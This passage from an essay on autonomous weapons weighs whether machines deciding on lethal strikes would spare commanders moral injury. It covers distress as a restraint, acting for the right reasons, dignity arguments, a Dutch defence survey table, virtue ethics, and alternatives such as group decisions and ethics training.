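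Alexander also cites studies of drone crews, who are far from physical danger. One found no significant difference between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft in their rates of mental health diagnoses, and others found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews. The studies show that distance gives little protection, but these crews still decide and fire, so the studies don't show what happens when a machine decides. Alexander calls his argument a theoretical exploration, and so far nobody seems to have tested it on users of autonomous weapons.

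A machine could cause the moral injury it is meant to prevent. Alexander quotes Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury if a system stops them from overseeing lethal force in line with their own values. An officer who has to use the machine despite thinking the legislator set the weight for civilians too low might well feel betrayed in Shay's sense.

### Distress as a restraint

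Some moral pressure may be worth keeping because it makes people careful. An officer who dreads killing a child will probably look at the video again. Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, accepts that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. But Alexander quotes him as writing that "someone should bear the moral burden of war", and he asks what sort of people we would be if we handed it to machines.

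Riesen replies that spreading responsibility might make a drone pilot careless but cannot change how a machine behaves. This is a good reply for a single attack, provided the machine decides as well as a good commander. It is less convincing for a long series of attacks. Suppose each strike is proportionate by itself and kills half a civilian on average. A commander orders four in a week, which kill two civilians, then feels uneasy and asks whether the campaign still needs a fifth. A machine that scores each strike separately might carry out 40, which kill 20 civilians. The designers could add a term for the running total, but they would have to foresee the problem, which the commander noticed because he felt uneasy.

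The restraint may also matter to governments, because voters have less reason to oppose a war if fewer soldiers come home dead or traumatised. Riesen answers that this objection applies to any technology that makes fighting safer, and that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be worse in this respect. He is right that the evidence is missing. But a soldier in body armour still has to think about the people he shoots, and a machine that spared him this as well would remove a different reason for reluctance.

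A commander's dread before a decision may prevent a bad strike, but the years of depression that can follow one come too late to prevent it. An army should want to keep some of the dread and treat the depression. It is unclear how far it can separate them, because the officers who care most about getting the decision right may also suffer most when it goes wrong.

### Killing for the right reasons

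Besides their argument about codifying morality, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make another that applies even to a machine that never decides wrongly. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* (Simpson, 2024) summarises it as the claim that such machines may not be deployed because they cannot act for the right reasons in matters of life and death.

A soldier's reasons for fighting might matter. Suppose a soldier who hates an ethnic group joins a just war because it lets him kill its members. He attacks only lawful targets and never causes excessive harm. Most people would still find something wrong with what he does, and with an army that deliberately recruited men like him. Purves and colleagues think a machine has a related defect because it has no reasons at all, neither hatred nor a wish to protect anyone.

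Skerker, Purves and Jenkins later conceded in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that this objection "cuts both ways". A machine that cannot act for good reasons also cannot act for bad ones, so if most soldiers killed from evil motives, we should welcome their replacement. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* calls the number of war crimes that American troops admitted in an army survey in Iraq staggering. The reply is fair where a machine would replace bad soldiers, but the objection still applies where it would replace a good commander.

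Another reply is that the right reasons can belong to the person who deploys the machine, since nobody expects a bullet to have reasons. *A case for "killer robots"* quotes the philosopher Susanne Burri, who thinks it is enough for a conscientious officer to use such machines only where he can identify sufficient conditions for permissible harm. Simpson also considers the argument unsound, and *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* adds that preserving human life can count in favour of the weapons.

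Burri's reply works well for a narrow task. But an officer who approves a strike because a goal function scored it +10 has a reason that may not be the one that justifies the strike, such as stopping a massacre. He could ask what the score stands for and decide whether that is worth the expected deaths. He would then be acting for the right reasons, but he would also have taken back much of the burden the machine was supposed to lift.

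### What is owed to those who die

Critics who appeal to dignity focus on the person being attacked. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity. As Skerker and colleagues explain his view, a just attacker must stand in a relationship with the person he attacks and acknowledge what makes that person a legitimate target, which a machine cannot do.

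Skerker and colleagues think Sparrow has not quite identified the problem. Their own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Soldiers on both sides give up their right not to be attacked, as if under a contract.
2. They give it up only to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life.
3. A machine has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality, so it cannot understand that value.
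4. A commander cannot pass his permission to kill on to something that could never hold it.
5. Therefore, a commander who lets a machine decide to kill enemy soldiers breaks the contract and disrespects them.

This explains why some people find such weapons repugnant even when they work perfectly. But few soldiers can have thought about the second premise when they enlisted, and a soldier might prefer a contract with whichever attacker makes fewer mistakes. The argument also concerns soldiers, and the boys on the sandbank at Kunduz had not given up any right, so it does not establish what a commander owed them. Sparrow admits that the strongest form of his argument depends on regarding the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool that a person uses to kill, he thinks that what respect requires is essentially set by convention.

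If respect is a convention, it helps to know what people think. Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019), in *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed 149 military and 90 civilian staff of the Dutch defence ministry. They also surveyed 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Both groups read a scenario in which an armed drone is protecting a convoy near Mosul. The drone identifies four people with weapon-shaped objects in a car approaching at high speed. It attacks, killing all four and five children playing nearby.

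In one version a human operates the drone, and in another it is autonomous. A third version adds that the autonomous drone weighs the pros and cons of several options before deciding, which is close to what a goal function would do. The same nine people die in every version, so the survey comes close to describing a machine that does exactly as well as a person. The table shows how strongly participants agreed with three statements, on a scale from 0 to 100.

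| Statement | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence staff: its actions respect human dignity | 36 | 28 and 24 |
| Defence staff: it can be trusted in future | 41 | 30 and 30 |
| Defence staff: it is to blame | 23 | 15 and 18 |
| Online sample: its actions respect human dignity | 29 | 31 and 31 |
| Online sample: it can be trusted in future | 43 | 40 and 42 |
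| Online sample: it is to blame | 29 | 49 and 50 |

The defence staff thought the autonomous drone showed less respect for dignity than the human-operated one, but they did not think the human-operated one showed much either. The online sample saw practically no difference between the two. Both groups worried more about the autonomous drone. So some people who work in defence do feel that machines violate dignity, but the feeling is not universal.

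The answers about blame are harder to interpret. The online sample blamed the drone much more when it was autonomous, which could mean that they blamed the people behind it less. The defence staff blamed the drone more when a human operated it, perhaps because they took blaming the drone to mean blaming its operator. Verdiesen and colleagues call their study exploratory. About 40 military staff recruited the defence sample by forwarding emails, and 227 of the 239 respondents in it were men.

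The survey did not include people who live under such drones, and it did not ask anyone to choose between respect and survival. If a commander wrongly killed ten villagers a year and a machine killed six, most villagers would probably choose the machine and care little about its reasons. This seems to me the best reply to the appeal to dignity, but it works only if the machine wrongly kills fewer people than the commander does. If both kill ten, the villagers are no safer with the machine, and only the commander's relief weighs against their claim to a decision by someone who understands death.

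It would be hard to tell a father that nobody who understood what his sons' deaths meant had decided on the strike, and that this was done to protect the commander's peace of mind. *Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* notes that the available measures of moral injury often neglect victims, so the research offers little help in weighing the father's suffering against the commander's.

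### Practical wisdom instead of a formula

De Wijze, Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan argue in *In Bello Proportionality* that the wide disagreement among experts casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance about how many civilian deaths are acceptable. They suggest looking at proportionality through virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do. Practical wisdom is Aristotle's term for the ability to see this in a particular case.

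For a virtue ethicist, the question is whether Colonel K. decided as a just and careful officer would, and less whether a given number of deaths was acceptable. His repeated checks with the informant and his choice of small bombs suggest care. But a virtue ethicist would also want to know whether he refused the low pass because he had thought about the people on the sandbank or because he had stopped thinking about them.

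This captures something that a count of the dead leaves out, but it protects civilians less predictably. One conscientious officer could allow 30 deaths and another 200, and nobody can inspect an officer's wisdom beforehand as they can a written limit. If the test is only what a wise person would do, a machine that always made the same choice as a wise person would pass. A virtue ethicist can reply that a wise decision includes understanding and caring about what is at stake. The machine would then fail however good its choices were, for much the same reason that it cannot act for the right reasons.

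Virtue ethics also gives some support to lifting the burden. *A Taste of Armageddon* treats moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just institutions are committed to preventing. An army that wants wise commanders has a reason to protect them from decisions that would ruin their judgement, but it also needs them to keep exercising that judgement. Rebera and Wood (2025) hold that martial virtues remain crucial to ethical decisions despite new technology, and cite the conduct of drone pilots in Ukraine. If they are right, officers who fight from a distance still need a moral education.

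### Lightening the burden without fixing the answer

An army can make hard decisions easier to bear while leaving them with people. Several officers could decide together on a planned strike, as on Riesen's panel. Each could write down a view before hearing the rest, so that none of them avoids responsibility by deferring to the others. This takes time. Colonel K. could hardly have convened eleven people at one in the morning, though he might have asked one other officer to argue against the strike.

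Legal advisers can relieve commanders of some uncertainty about what the law allows. They help less when the law permits both attacking and holding fire, which is often when the moral choice is hardest. *Moral Philosophy as a Force Protection Measure*, published in The Strategy Bridge, describes Deane-Peter Baker's proposal to address this by placing people with ethical training in military units as experts and role models. The article focuses more on ethics education as protection against moral injury. This could work if officers learned to tell guilt from regret. An officer who understands why a killing was permissible may still grieve over it, but he has less reason to think of himself as a murderer.

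Officers can also rehearse hard decisions. Alexander recommends including ethical dilemmas with AI decision systems in exercises and discussing such decisions regularly within units. Like setting a goal function, rehearsal lets people think about hard cases before they are under fire. But it leaves the officer free to notice that the real case is different, and it helps maintain his moral skill. TNO's idea of questioning a machine about hypothetical scenarios would suit this training, because officers could argue with the machine's answers even if the army never let it choose a target.

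Fairer reviews would reduce an officer's fear of unjust blame, but they would not stop him from dreading a child's death, and probably should not. If betrayal causes much of the injury, senior officers could also help by explaining their orders and publicly accepting their share of responsibility when a lawful strike went wrong. For the distress that remains, Alexander suggests learning from the US Air Force, which places mental health staff and chaplains in units.

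No study seems to have compared these measures with a goal function. The measures help least when there is almost no time to decide, as when dozens of armed drones are approaching a compound. A machine may then have to fire because people are too slow, and any relief it gives the commander is a side effect.
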